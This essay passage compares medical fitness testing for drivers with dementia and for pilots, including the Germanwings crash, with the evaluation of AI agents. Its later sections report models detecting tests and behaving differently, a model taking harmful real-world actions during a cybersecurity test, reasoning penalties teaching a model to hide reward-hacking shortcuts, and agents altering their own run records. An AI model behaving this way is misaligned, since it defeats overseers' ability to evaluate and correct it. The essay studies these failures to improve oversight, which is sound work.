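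Two follow-ups tried it on people with related conditions. The Dutch team applied it to 18 patients with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable loss of mental ability that still leaves people able to manage everyday life. Twelve passed the road test. The combined score still ranked the patients well, with an AUC of 0.944, but the original cut-offs classified only 14 of the 18 correctly and cleared two of the six unsafe drivers. A new cut-off classified 16 correctly and cleared no unsafe drivers, but the team chose it after seeing the results. The interviews, with an AUC of 0.528, were little better than guessing.

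The method did much worse in *Assessing Fitness to Drive in Patients With Different Types of Dementia* (2018), which covered 34 patients with vascular dementia, frontotemporal dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies. The combined score had an AUC of 0.635, which could easily be chance in such a small group. The cognitive tests alone still had some value, with an AUC of 0.786, but the simulator score fell to 0.404. The researchers concluded that different types of dementia need different assessments.

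This result complicates the choice between judging by function and judging by diagnosis, because a doctor needs the diagnosis to know which functional tests to trust. The 92.7 per cent figure still lacks the confirmation that Piersma and colleagues asked for, since neither follow-up tested a new group of people with Alzheimer's disease.

An accuracy figure can also mislead a licensing authority when most applicants are safe. In another study, 52 of 65 people with dementia drove safely on a road test. Equations from earlier research classified 48 of the 63 people with complete data correctly, or 76 per cent. Clearing everybody would have been correct 80 per cent of the time, but would have identified none of the unsafe drivers. The equations were more useful than clearing everybody because they could identify some people to send for a road test.

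In a meta-analysis of 27 studies, every kind of cognitive test was related to driving ability when the studies included healthy people for comparison. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, which account for about 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in driving scores. Without the healthy people, most of the correlations became small or disappeared. The main exception was tests of how well people perceive shapes and distances, which were still moderately correlated with driving, whether it was measured on or off the road.

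The healthy people raised the correlations because they did well on both the cognitive tests and the driving. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading ability across a school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't help predict which of two pupils of the same age reads better. Most of the tests are poor at distinguishing between two drivers with dementia, which is what doctors need them to do. Doctors rarely need a test to tell a healthy driver from one with dementia.

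Researchers are still looking for better tests. Stefanidis, Mieran and Summers (2025) did another meta-analysis of cognitively impaired drivers, *Standardised neuropsychological test correlates of driving performance in mild cognitive impairment*. In *Identifying neuropsychological correlates of driving performance in older adults*, Stefanidis, Larue and colleagues found small to moderate links between cognitive test results and driving performance among older adults in general. They described these links as a starting point for developing screening tools.

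Doctors don't do well by judgement alone either. *Fitness-to-drive Disagreements in Individuals with Dementia* (Ranchet, Tant and colleagues, 2017) compared physicians' and road assessors' recommendations for the same 68 drivers at a Belgian assessment centre. Each recommendation was favourable, reserved or unfavourable. The physicians and road assessors agreed on 43 per cent of the drivers, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The physicians were more lenient with 24 drivers and harsher with 15. All 68 had dementia, so the diagnosis alone could not have separated the good drivers from the bad.

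### The road test is a stand-in too

A licensing authority wants to prevent crashes, and the road test is only a proxy for crash risk. All of these studies still treat its result as the correct judgment of fitness to drive, and *Driving and dementia* reports that the British Psychological Society calls the test the "gold standard".

Among Piersma's participants, five of the 81 patients (6 per cent) and three of the 45 healthy drivers (7 per cent) had had a car accident in the previous year. Fifty-seven per cent of the patients failed the road test, compared with 11 per cent of the healthy drivers.

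Eight accidents are far too few to show that the patients were as safe as the others, and people who had already had a bad crash may have stopped driving before the study began. Crashes are too rare to separate good drivers from bad ones in a study of 126 people, so researchers use a 45-minute road test, which gives a result for every driver.

Nobody knew how reliable that result was. Piersma and colleagues pointed out that two drivers on the same route will meet different traffic, and that chance can affect the result of a single short drive. They suggested testing the same people several times to see whether they got the same verdict, and then following their everyday driving. Reviewers of the wider research have argued that it doesn't show that assessing drivers reduces crashes or helps people stay mobile.

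Watching people drive over a longer period may be better than watching them once. Practical Neurology's *Driving Patterns May Reveal Early Cognitive Decline* (2025) describes a study that tracked the cars of 298 older drivers by satellite. Models using the driving data identified mild cognitive impairment with up to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for models using cognitive tests, genes and background. The method avoids the short test, but it predicts a diagnosis rather than driving ability, and the Dutch studies show that many people with the diagnosis can drive.

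### Benchmarks as road tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of marking the results, and it is the closest thing AI developers have to a road test. The agent does the real task or something like it, and the tester counts the successes. Like a road test, a benchmark stands in for something harder to observe, which here is how the agent will behave in a customer's business.

The evidence from dementia suggests caution about relying on benchmarks, though applying it to AI is an inference. Benchmark scores may correlate well with success in real work across a group ranging from weak old models to strong new ones, just as cognitive tests did when researchers included healthy drivers. But the correlation could be much weaker between two strong new models, which is the comparison a company choosing an agent has to make. Tests that work for one developer's models may also fail for another's,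 as the Dutch method failed for other dementias.

Most benchmarks also report only the average success rate from a single attempt at each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides most of what a user needs to know. Their alternative comes from safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, where certifiers ask how a machine behaves under stress and how badly it can fail. They draw on the certification of aircraft rather than the medical examination of pilots, but make much the same complaint about short tests.

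They propose twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when its tools fail, when data arrives in another format and when the user words the request differently |
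| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

*The twelve reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues.*

The formula for consistent outcomes is simple. The tester runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. The task then scores:

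(2p − 1)²

The agent's outcome consistency is its average consistency score over all tasks. A task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time.

Take two invented agents that each attempt three tasks five times. The first succeeds in all five runs of one task, four runs of another and none of the third. Its consistency is:

(1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3 = 0.79

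The second agent succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so each task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², which makes the agent's consistency 0.04. Both agents succeed in nine runs out of fifteen, so each would score 60 per cent on an ordinary benchmark.

In medical terms, the first agent's failures are nearly all persistent. It can't do the third task, any test of that task will show this, and a customer can avoid giving the agent that task. The second agent's failures are episodic, because it can do every task but might fail at any of them. Rabanser and colleagues don't draw this comparison with medicine, but their formula in effect measures the extent to which an agent's failures are persistent.

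Under this formula, an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. With just five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. An agent that fails once in 100 runs would pass all five 95 per cent of the time.

The team applied the measures on two benchmarks to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings and issue refunds.

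The researchers ran every task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the developers allowed it. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of one in five, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was. Another AI model checked the runs for broken rules.

Success rates rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to tackle a task.

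Most of the agents handled failing tools and changed formats well. Many had more trouble with reworded requests, which is odd because rewording a request shouldn't make a task harder than a broken tool does. A tester who always words an instruction the same way would miss this weakness.

The models' stated confidence had become more accurate overall. Answers that a recent model gave with 80 per cent confidence were right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But a user also needs the agent's confidence to be lower on the answers it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured this with an AUC, the same statistic Piersma's team used for drivers. The AUC generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's confidence, like the patients', may be a fair guide to its general ability without showing when it is about to fail.

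Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common breach in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with other good scores would hide rare but severe breaches, a problem that applies to any certificate. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a breach's probability and its severity, so an agent that commits the worst kind of breach in one run out of 100 would still score 0.99.

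These results come from two benchmarks and one way of connecting the models to tools, and developers have released stronger models since. The marking can also be wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, the agents' confidence looked much better on the corrected one, because an agent that is confident and right seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Marking errors are easier to find in a benchmark than in a road test, because anyone can recheck the answer key but nobody can replay the drive.

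### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on much easier questions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions.

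The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100 per cent on a lenient score, which requires only one success in four, and averaged 85.8 per cent on a strict score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. The gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

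Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The strict score is still closer to what a customer experiences, because an agent's job has many steps. If every step mattered, a job with twenty steps at 97 per cent each would go right about 54 per cent of the time.

The lenient score shows that the best models could do these tasks, so their failures were mostly episodic. A tester who asked each question once would have missed many of these failures, and one who allowed several tries and counted the best would have missed them all. The second method is roughly how learner drivers are tested, since they can retake the test until they pass.

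The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A developer can use this even without knowing the cause, for example by not letting an agent approve payments from photographs of receipts.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and that people would be shocked to see a leading model fail. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The exam also left out tools and long tasks, so the results describe the model alone, not a complete agent. Like other tests designed to find weaknesses, it is better at showing that a weakness exists than at measuring how often it will matter.

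### Whether a model can have a diagnosis

Repeated testing works only for fairly common failures. For rare ones, medicine would turn to diagnosis and history, and AI may have counterparts to both.

Interpretability researchers can examine a model's internal activity, as Okcu and colleagues did when they trained classifiers to read an agent's position on a grid. A model's training resembles a medical history. A developer who learns that a training run rewarded a model for faking test results has reason to worry about the model, as a doctor would about a driver who has had a head injury.

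A medical diagnosis is useful for licensing because researchers have followed people with the same condition over time. Doctors largely agree on what counts as epilepsy, and researchers have counted seizures in many people who have it, so a doctor who diagnoses it can look up the risk of a seizure. AI has no agreed list of conditions, and nobody has followed a large group of models with a given condition to see how often they fail.

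Suppose an examiner finds a pattern of activity that appears when an agent conceals a mistake from its user. Before basing a certificate on it, a regulator would need to know how often agents with the pattern conceal mistakes in real work, and how often agents without it do. Until someone has measured both rates, the pattern is like an unfamiliar shadow on a brain scan. It justifies a closer look, but the regulator shouldn't clear an agent just because it lacks the pattern.

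Developers could gather some of this evidence in a way that doctors can't, by deliberately training a few hundred small models with a known fault, training others without it, and comparing how the two groups behave. But a deliberate fault may look different inside the model from an accidental one, and small models may not resemble large ones. The Dutch researchers' score for Alzheimer's disease stopped working when they applied it to a related disease, and the difference between these test models and real ones could be greater than the difference between the two diseases.

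If the evidence did exist, a regulator could apply it with less regard for individual cases than a licensing authority can. The main objection to diagnosis-based rules is that they are unfair to able people, such as the 35 patients who passed the Dutch road test. A developer who has to withdraw a model because of its training history loses money, and customers lose a useful tool, but nobody loses their independence over a fault they may not have. Wrongly barring a model does less harm than wrongly barring a person, so weaker evidence could justify barring a model.

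### Which failures a performance test can catch

If the agent that pays invoices always misreads amounts in a foreign currency, a test that includes even one such invoice will expose the fault. This resembles the dementia case, and an ordinary benchmark is good at detecting such faults.

If the agent pays a duplicate invoice one time in twenty, a single test will probably miss the fault, but about sixty runs have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the agent fails only when a supplier phrases a request unusually, sixty identical runs may all succeed, so the tester has to vary the wording, as Rabanser and colleagues did. Both kinds of test are affordable, so a developer who reports only the average of single tries has little excuse for omitting them.

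Most testing budgets are too small to find a fault that appears once in a million runs, and repeating a test won't reveal a fault that depends on something absent from it. Such faults are the agent's equivalent of epilepsy, and a regulator who wanted to judge them as doctors judge epilepsy would need diagnoses and follow-up studies that don't yet exist. Performance tests can also miss faults in a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves better during the test.

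Piersma and colleagues suggested using two cut-offs instead of one. Drivers with very good scores would keep their licences, those with very bad scores would lose them, and everyone in between would take a road test. For agents, only the lower cut-off seems safe to use at present. A bad benchmark score is enough to reject an agent for a job, but even an excellent score should only qualify it for a longer trial on real work, where someone can correct its mistakes.

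## Concealment in medical examinations and test awareness in AI models

A doctor can measure a pilot's eyesight and record their heart rhythm, but has to ask about blackouts, panic attacks and drinking. Pilots know they may lose their jobs if they answer honestly, and some lie. People who test AI models have a related difficulty, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

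### What the examiner takes on trust

Before each medical exam, an American pilot must fill in an FAA form listing current medicines and every visit to a health professional in the past three years. The pilot must also say whether they have ever had any of a long list of conditions, including epilepsy, unexplained loss of consciousness and mental disorders. Lying on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. But the examiner usually can't see the pilot's other medical records, so a lie may never be discovered.

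*Medical Histories of 61 Aviation Accident Pilots with Postmortem SSRI Antidepressant Residues* (Sen, Akin and colleagues, 2007) examined pilots whose toxicology results showed a common type of antidepressant in their bodies when they died. Of the 59 whose FAA medical records were found, 52 had told the FAA about neither the drug nor any psychological condition. The FAA did not allow pilots to fly on these drugs at the time, so a pilot who admitted taking one would have been grounded. Pilots who die in crashes are not typical pilots, and the study can't show how many others were hiding a prescription.

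Authorities can also compare records. In August 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that the FAA was investigating about 4,800 pilots, all military veterans, who might have been hiding conditions for which they were collecting disability benefits. By then the FAA had closed about half the cases and told about 60 pilots to stop flying while it reviewed their files.

A clean medical form is better evidence of health when more sick pilots report their illness. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pilots have depression. If half of them report it, 950 pilots hand in clean forms and 50 of those are depressed, or about 5 per cent. If only ten report it, 90 of the 990 pilots with clean forms are depressed, or about 9 per cent, which is close to the 10 per cent rate among all pilots.

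A pilot who conceals an illness knows about it and has a reason to hide it, unlike a brain-injured patient with impaired insight. Changing the pilot's incentives might therefore change what the pilot reports.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, published their *Final Report* a year later, and much of it concerns the co-pilot's medical certificate.

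He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008, during his training. In April 2009, while he was taking antidepressants, the airline's aeromedical centre refused to renew his certificate. He got it back that July, after his psychiatrist reported a full recovery, but it would become invalid if the depression returned. The examiners who saw him over the next five years knew about the episode and this restriction. They talked to him, observed his behaviour and found nothing that called for a psychiatric assessment.

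The co-pilot's last medical was in July 2014. The BEA dated the first symptoms of his new illness, possibly a psychotic depression, to December, so no examiner could have found it in July. His next medical was not due until the following summer. Until then, the system relied on him to report himself, and he contacted no aviation doctor.

He did see other doctors. One of them diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder in February 2015 and referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist. On 10 March, two weeks before the crash, the same doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants and sleeping pills. His doctors wrote several sick notes, but he did not give the airline all of them. None of the doctors alerted any authority.

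A German doctor who breaks a patient's confidence can go to prison for up to a year. The law allows disclosure to avert an imminent danger, but the BEA found no clear German guidelines on when a threat to public safety outweighs confidentiality.

The investigators thought the co-pilot probably feared losing his career. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance to replace his income if he became unfit to fly. In a December 2014 email, he complained that the condition on his certificate made such insurance hard to get. The record of his first illness had therefore increased the financial risk of reporting a second.

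The BEA asked for planned follow-up of pilots with a psychiatric history, and for rules under which some pilots could fly while taking antidepressants under medical supervision. It argued that airlines should reduce the financial loss to pilots who become unfit to fly and set up peer support groups. It also asked European and German bodies to tell doctors when they may break patient confidentiality. It did not recommend relying on a more thorough annual examination.

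Self-reporting failed here. It is harder to say whether a less damaging way to disclose would have saved the 150 people who died, because this man was perhaps psychotic and planning a suicide, and someone in that state may not respond to better insurance. The reforms may do more for the much larger number of pilots with ordinary depression or anxiety, who can still weigh the consequences of seeing a doctor.

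### How many pilots stay silent

Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016) surveyed airline pilots anonymously for *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts*. Of the 1,848 who completed a standard depression questionnaire, 12.6 per cent scored above the usual threshold for depression, and 4.1 per cent reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Pilots who gave answers like these in a certification medical would have faced further questions, although a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

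*Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman, Aden and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,765 pilots about concealment. Of these, 56.1 per cent said that fear of losing their medical certificate had led them to avoid healthcare in some way. About 46 per cent had sought informal medical advice, for instance by talking off the record to a doctor they knew, and about 27 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire.

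Hoffman's survey relied on volunteers, and pilots with a grievance against the medical system may have been more likely to take part. The 56 per cent also combines very different acts, since a pilot who asked a friend about a sore knee would count the same as one who hid a seizure. But about 27 per cent admitted to dishonesty, with little to gain from doing so. Even if the true share were half that, many of the forms examiners read would be unreliable.

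In 2023, the US transport department's inspector general similarly concluded that the FAA evaluated pilots thoroughly once it knew about a mental health problem, but that pilots' reluctance to disclose such problems limited how far the agency could reduce the risk.

### Making it cheaper to tell the truth

In October 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a US airliner tried to shut down both engines, but the crew stopped him. Soon afterwards the FAA set up a committee on mental health and medical clearances, with members from the industry, the unions and medicine.

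The committee's April 2024 report made 24 recommendations. It described fear, stigma, distrust of the FAA, lost income and a slow process as barriers to seeking help. It recommended a non-punitive way for pilots to disclose mental health conditions and treatment, and a review of the rule that they report every visit to a mental health professional. Other recommendations covered peer support, better training for examiners and ways to reduce pilots' financial losses. In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Mental Health in Aviation Act, which would require the FAA to act on the committee's work within two years.

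Even a non-punitive policy has consequences, because the FAA still has to ground a pilot who is too ill to fly. But it can reduce how long pilots wait for a decision, how much the tests cost and how many mild conditions lead to grounding.

The FAA had already tried this with antidepressants. In 2010 it began to allow pilots to fly on four of these drugs if their condition was stable. It also gave pilots six months to disclose earlier depression or antidepressant use without civil penalties. Australia had accepted pilots on antidepressants since the 1980s, and *Antidepressant Use and Safety in Civil Aviation* (Ross, Griffiths and colleagues, 2007) compared their records with those of similar pilots who were not taking the drugs. It found no significant difference in accidents or incidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support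 the old ban. Regulators should instead compare pilots on antidepressants with depressed pilots who fly untreated or in secret, but no one has a list of those pilots.

Peer support programmes let pilots talk to another pilot before they have decided to tell anyone official. The programme trains these peers, and a mental health professional supervises them. The conversation stays confidential unless the caller seems to be a serious danger. Since February 2021, European airlines have had to give their pilots access to such a programme. The evidence for these programmes is mostly data on how many pilots call and how they rate the help, which doesn't show that fewer unfit pilots fly.

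The Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS), despite its name, is a return-to-work programme for American pilots with alcohol or drug problems. It dates from the 1970s and involves the FAA, the airlines and the pilots' unions. A pilot who enters it stops flying, goes through treatment, often as an inpatient, and then sees a specially trained examiner, a psychiatrist and a psychologist. If the FAA agrees, the pilot returns to work under a special certificate, with random alcohol and drug tests, regular meetings, and reports from colleagues and managers, usually for years.

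Supporters of HIMS say that 85 to 90 per cent of its pilots succeed in the long term. A US National Academies committee reported in *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023) that it could not get the data it needed to check how well the programme works. Thousands of pilots have returned to work through HIMS, so it offers a real alternative to hiding a problem. It is less certain how many relapse, or how many others stay silent because they dread years of monitoring.

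HIMS rewards a pilot for admitting the problem and, unlike peer support, then checks sobriety with laboratory tests instead of relying on the pilot's word. An amnesty without such checks would bring in more confessions, but the authority would be unsure what to do with them.

### When the doctor reports instead

Authorities can also learn of a patient's condition from the doctor. Canadian law requires doctors to report pilots whose condition may endanger a flight, and most provinces also require them to report unfit drivers. Most American states let doctors decide whether to report drivers.

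The best-known evidence comes from Ontario, which in 2006 began paying doctors each time they warned a patient who might be unfit to drive and reported the patient to the licensing authority. In *Physicians' Warnings for Unfit Drivers and the Risk of Trauma from Road Crashes*, Redelmeier, Yarnell and colleagues (2012) followed 100,075 patients warned between April 2006 and the end of 2009. They counted only crashes in which the patient was driving and went to an emergency department.

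There were 1,430 of these crashes in the three years before the warnings and 273 in the year after. The yearly rate fell by a little over 40 per cent, from 4.76 to 2.73 per 1,000 patients. If the warnings caused the whole drop, doctors prevented about one such crash for every 490 patients they warned.

The warnings probably did not cause all of the fall in crashes. A crash can lead a doctor to warn a patient, and in that case the crash rate before the warning is unusually high and would have fallen anyway. But the patients were hurt as passengers or pedestrians about as often as before, which suggests that the change came from their driving and not from their general health. Some presumably stopped driving, as the warning intended.

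Redelmeier and colleagues also found that after the warnings, patients made more emergency visits for depression and fewer return visits to the doctor who had warned them. For a driver with a progressive disease, the drop in return visits may be more dangerous, because a patient who stops seeing the doctor may also stop getting treatment, and the doctor can no longer report that the disease has got worse.

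The study could not count people who heard about the warnings and kept quiet about their symptoms at their next appointment. *Impact of Mandatory Physician Reporting on Accident Risk in Epilepsy* (McLachlan, Starreveld and Lee, 2007) looked for a net effect by comparing epilepsy patients in Ontario, where doctors must report them, with those in Alberta, where doctors need not. It found no sign that compulsory reporting reduced accidents. The two results are compatible because a warning can make the patient who receives it safer while the threat of one leads other patients to conceal their symptoms.

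The argument for reporting is much stronger in the Germanwings case, because a doctor had recommended that a pilot who was still flying passengers go to hospital for a possible psychosis. A duty to report only a few dangerous conditions in a few jobs would have covered him, and it would give the many pilots with mild anxiety less reason to avoid their doctors than a broader duty would.

### Models that suspect a test

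Pilots always know when they are having a medical. Knowing this does little harm to the parts of the examination that are hard to fake, such as the eye test, and it can even make a pilot look less healthy, since many people's blood pressure rises in front of a doctor. It matters most when the doctor asks questions or observes behaviour, and safety tests of AI models consist almost entirely of these two methods.

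Test awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is evaluating it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks for it when testing models before release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

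Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is or changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how often test awareness affected a model's choices. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judging model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether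 those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't tell which way to correct the test results.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. During long tasks, the models came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests than in real use.

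Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. A model that treats a test as a measure of whether it finishes the job may ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

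*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small forum study, seems to contradict this, but the two results may be consistent. Adding one line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in a trap scenario from 34 to 7 per cent, but barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", which comes close to telling the model the purpose of the test. The work took a couple of days and used one scenario for the comparison, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

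Test awareness also makes it harder to explain why a model has improved. In the summer of 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests. The improvement would support certifying a model if it came from training, but would be almost no support if the model had only become better at recognising tests.

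A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that is willing to do harm whenever it thinks nothing is real can do real harm if it is wrong even once.

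### Penalising what a model admits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. A model might write that it can't solve a problem properly and will instead write code that passes the automatic checks. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without solving the problem.

A developer who reads such a passage may want to train the model out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The run was not part of any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's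 solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.

The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Google also ran a comparable training process in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. In that process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

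The earlier arithmetic about medical forms also applies here. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 runs. (That number is invented, but the percentages of unmentioned shortcuts that follow are Google's.) If 11.2 per cent of shortcuts go unmentioned, the reasoning mentions no shortcut in 911 runs, and about 11 of those (1.2 per cent) contain one. If 36.4 per cent go unmentioned, the figure is about 36 of 936 (3.9 per cent). Fewer runs now mention a shortcut, but a run that mentions none is about three times as likely as before to contain one.

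Pilots face a similar incentive. The FAA grounds pilots for illness, but it can act only on illnesses it knows about, so in practice the penalty falls on pilots who disclose them. In Google's run, the penalty was meant to discourage the shortcut, but it also partly discouraged mentioning it. In both cases, the overseer made honest reports rarer and clean reports less informative. Google was not studying pilots, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that AI developers should treat a model's reasoning as doctors would like to treat a medical history, and not use it to score the model.

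It is hard to avoid punishing disclosure, because a developer can do it without meaning to. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts, it may have picked the most honest version or just the one that discloses the least. Similarly, an airline that promoted only pilots whose medical forms listed no conditions could reward pilots who hid theirs along with those who were healthy.

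### Where the likeness stops

A pilot who has read the rules and has a mortgage decides not to mention panic attacks because of what may happen next. Google's result can be explained without assuming that the model made a similar calculation. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the model more reward, so it can make a model less likely to mention a shortcut even if the model has never weighed the consequences of honesty.

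The remedies differ for the same reason. When the FAA offered its amnesty in 2010, a pilot who had been hiding a prescription could disclose it immediately, because the pilot already knew about it. Lifting a penalty after training has finished does not change the model. The developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version, and every copy in use keeps the behavior until then. Peer support and insurance also have no obvious counterpart, since a model has no income to protect.

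OpenAI did find, though, that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is present, 凤凰网科技 reports. That looks more like a pilot withholding information from a medical examiner, but it doesn't show that the agents had anything to hide.

Developers also have evidence that no aviation doctor could obtain. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An aviation authority that read every pilot's messages and medical notes would find more illness, but pilots would presumably avoid doctors even more than they do now.

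However, reviewers can find incidents in logs only if they know that the logs exist and what to look for. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

Readings of a model's internal activity might reveal test awareness that the model never states. A doctor has no comparable way to check a pilot who denies being depressed. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring methods are new and their limits poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI has also reported agents that tried to alter records of their own runs, although the agents were open about it in their reasoning.

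For most ordinary faults, the log of actions is still the best check because it doesn't depend on the model's account. If an agent that handles invoices reports that it matched every payment to a contract, the log will show whether it opened the contracts. A developer can penalise the agent for skipping them without grading its reasoning. HIMS takes roughly this approach with pilots, testing their blood for alcohol while encouraging them to talk.

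## Repeat examinations by calendar or after a change

A pilot who passes a medical in January may be ill by June, so medical certificates expire. Recertification is the repeat examination that a pilot or driver needs to keep a certificate. It can fall due on a set date or after a change, such as an illness.

Examining people by date assumes that their health declines gradually, that the examiner can detect the decline, and that the next examination comes before the person is dangerous. The last assumption is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a doctor could detect an illness for L months before it makes a pilot dangerous, and examinations are T months apart. If L is shorter than T and the illness begins at a random time, then:

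chance that an examination falls in time = L/T

If an illness shows warning signs for three months, the chance that an examination falls within that period is one in four with yearly examinations and one in two with six-monthly ones. Yearly examinations give two chances to find an illness that develops over two years. The Germanwings co-pilot crashed the plane less than four months after his first symptoms, so a yearly medical had at most about a one-in-three chance of falling within that time, and he could still have lied to the examiner.

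### How long a certificate lasts

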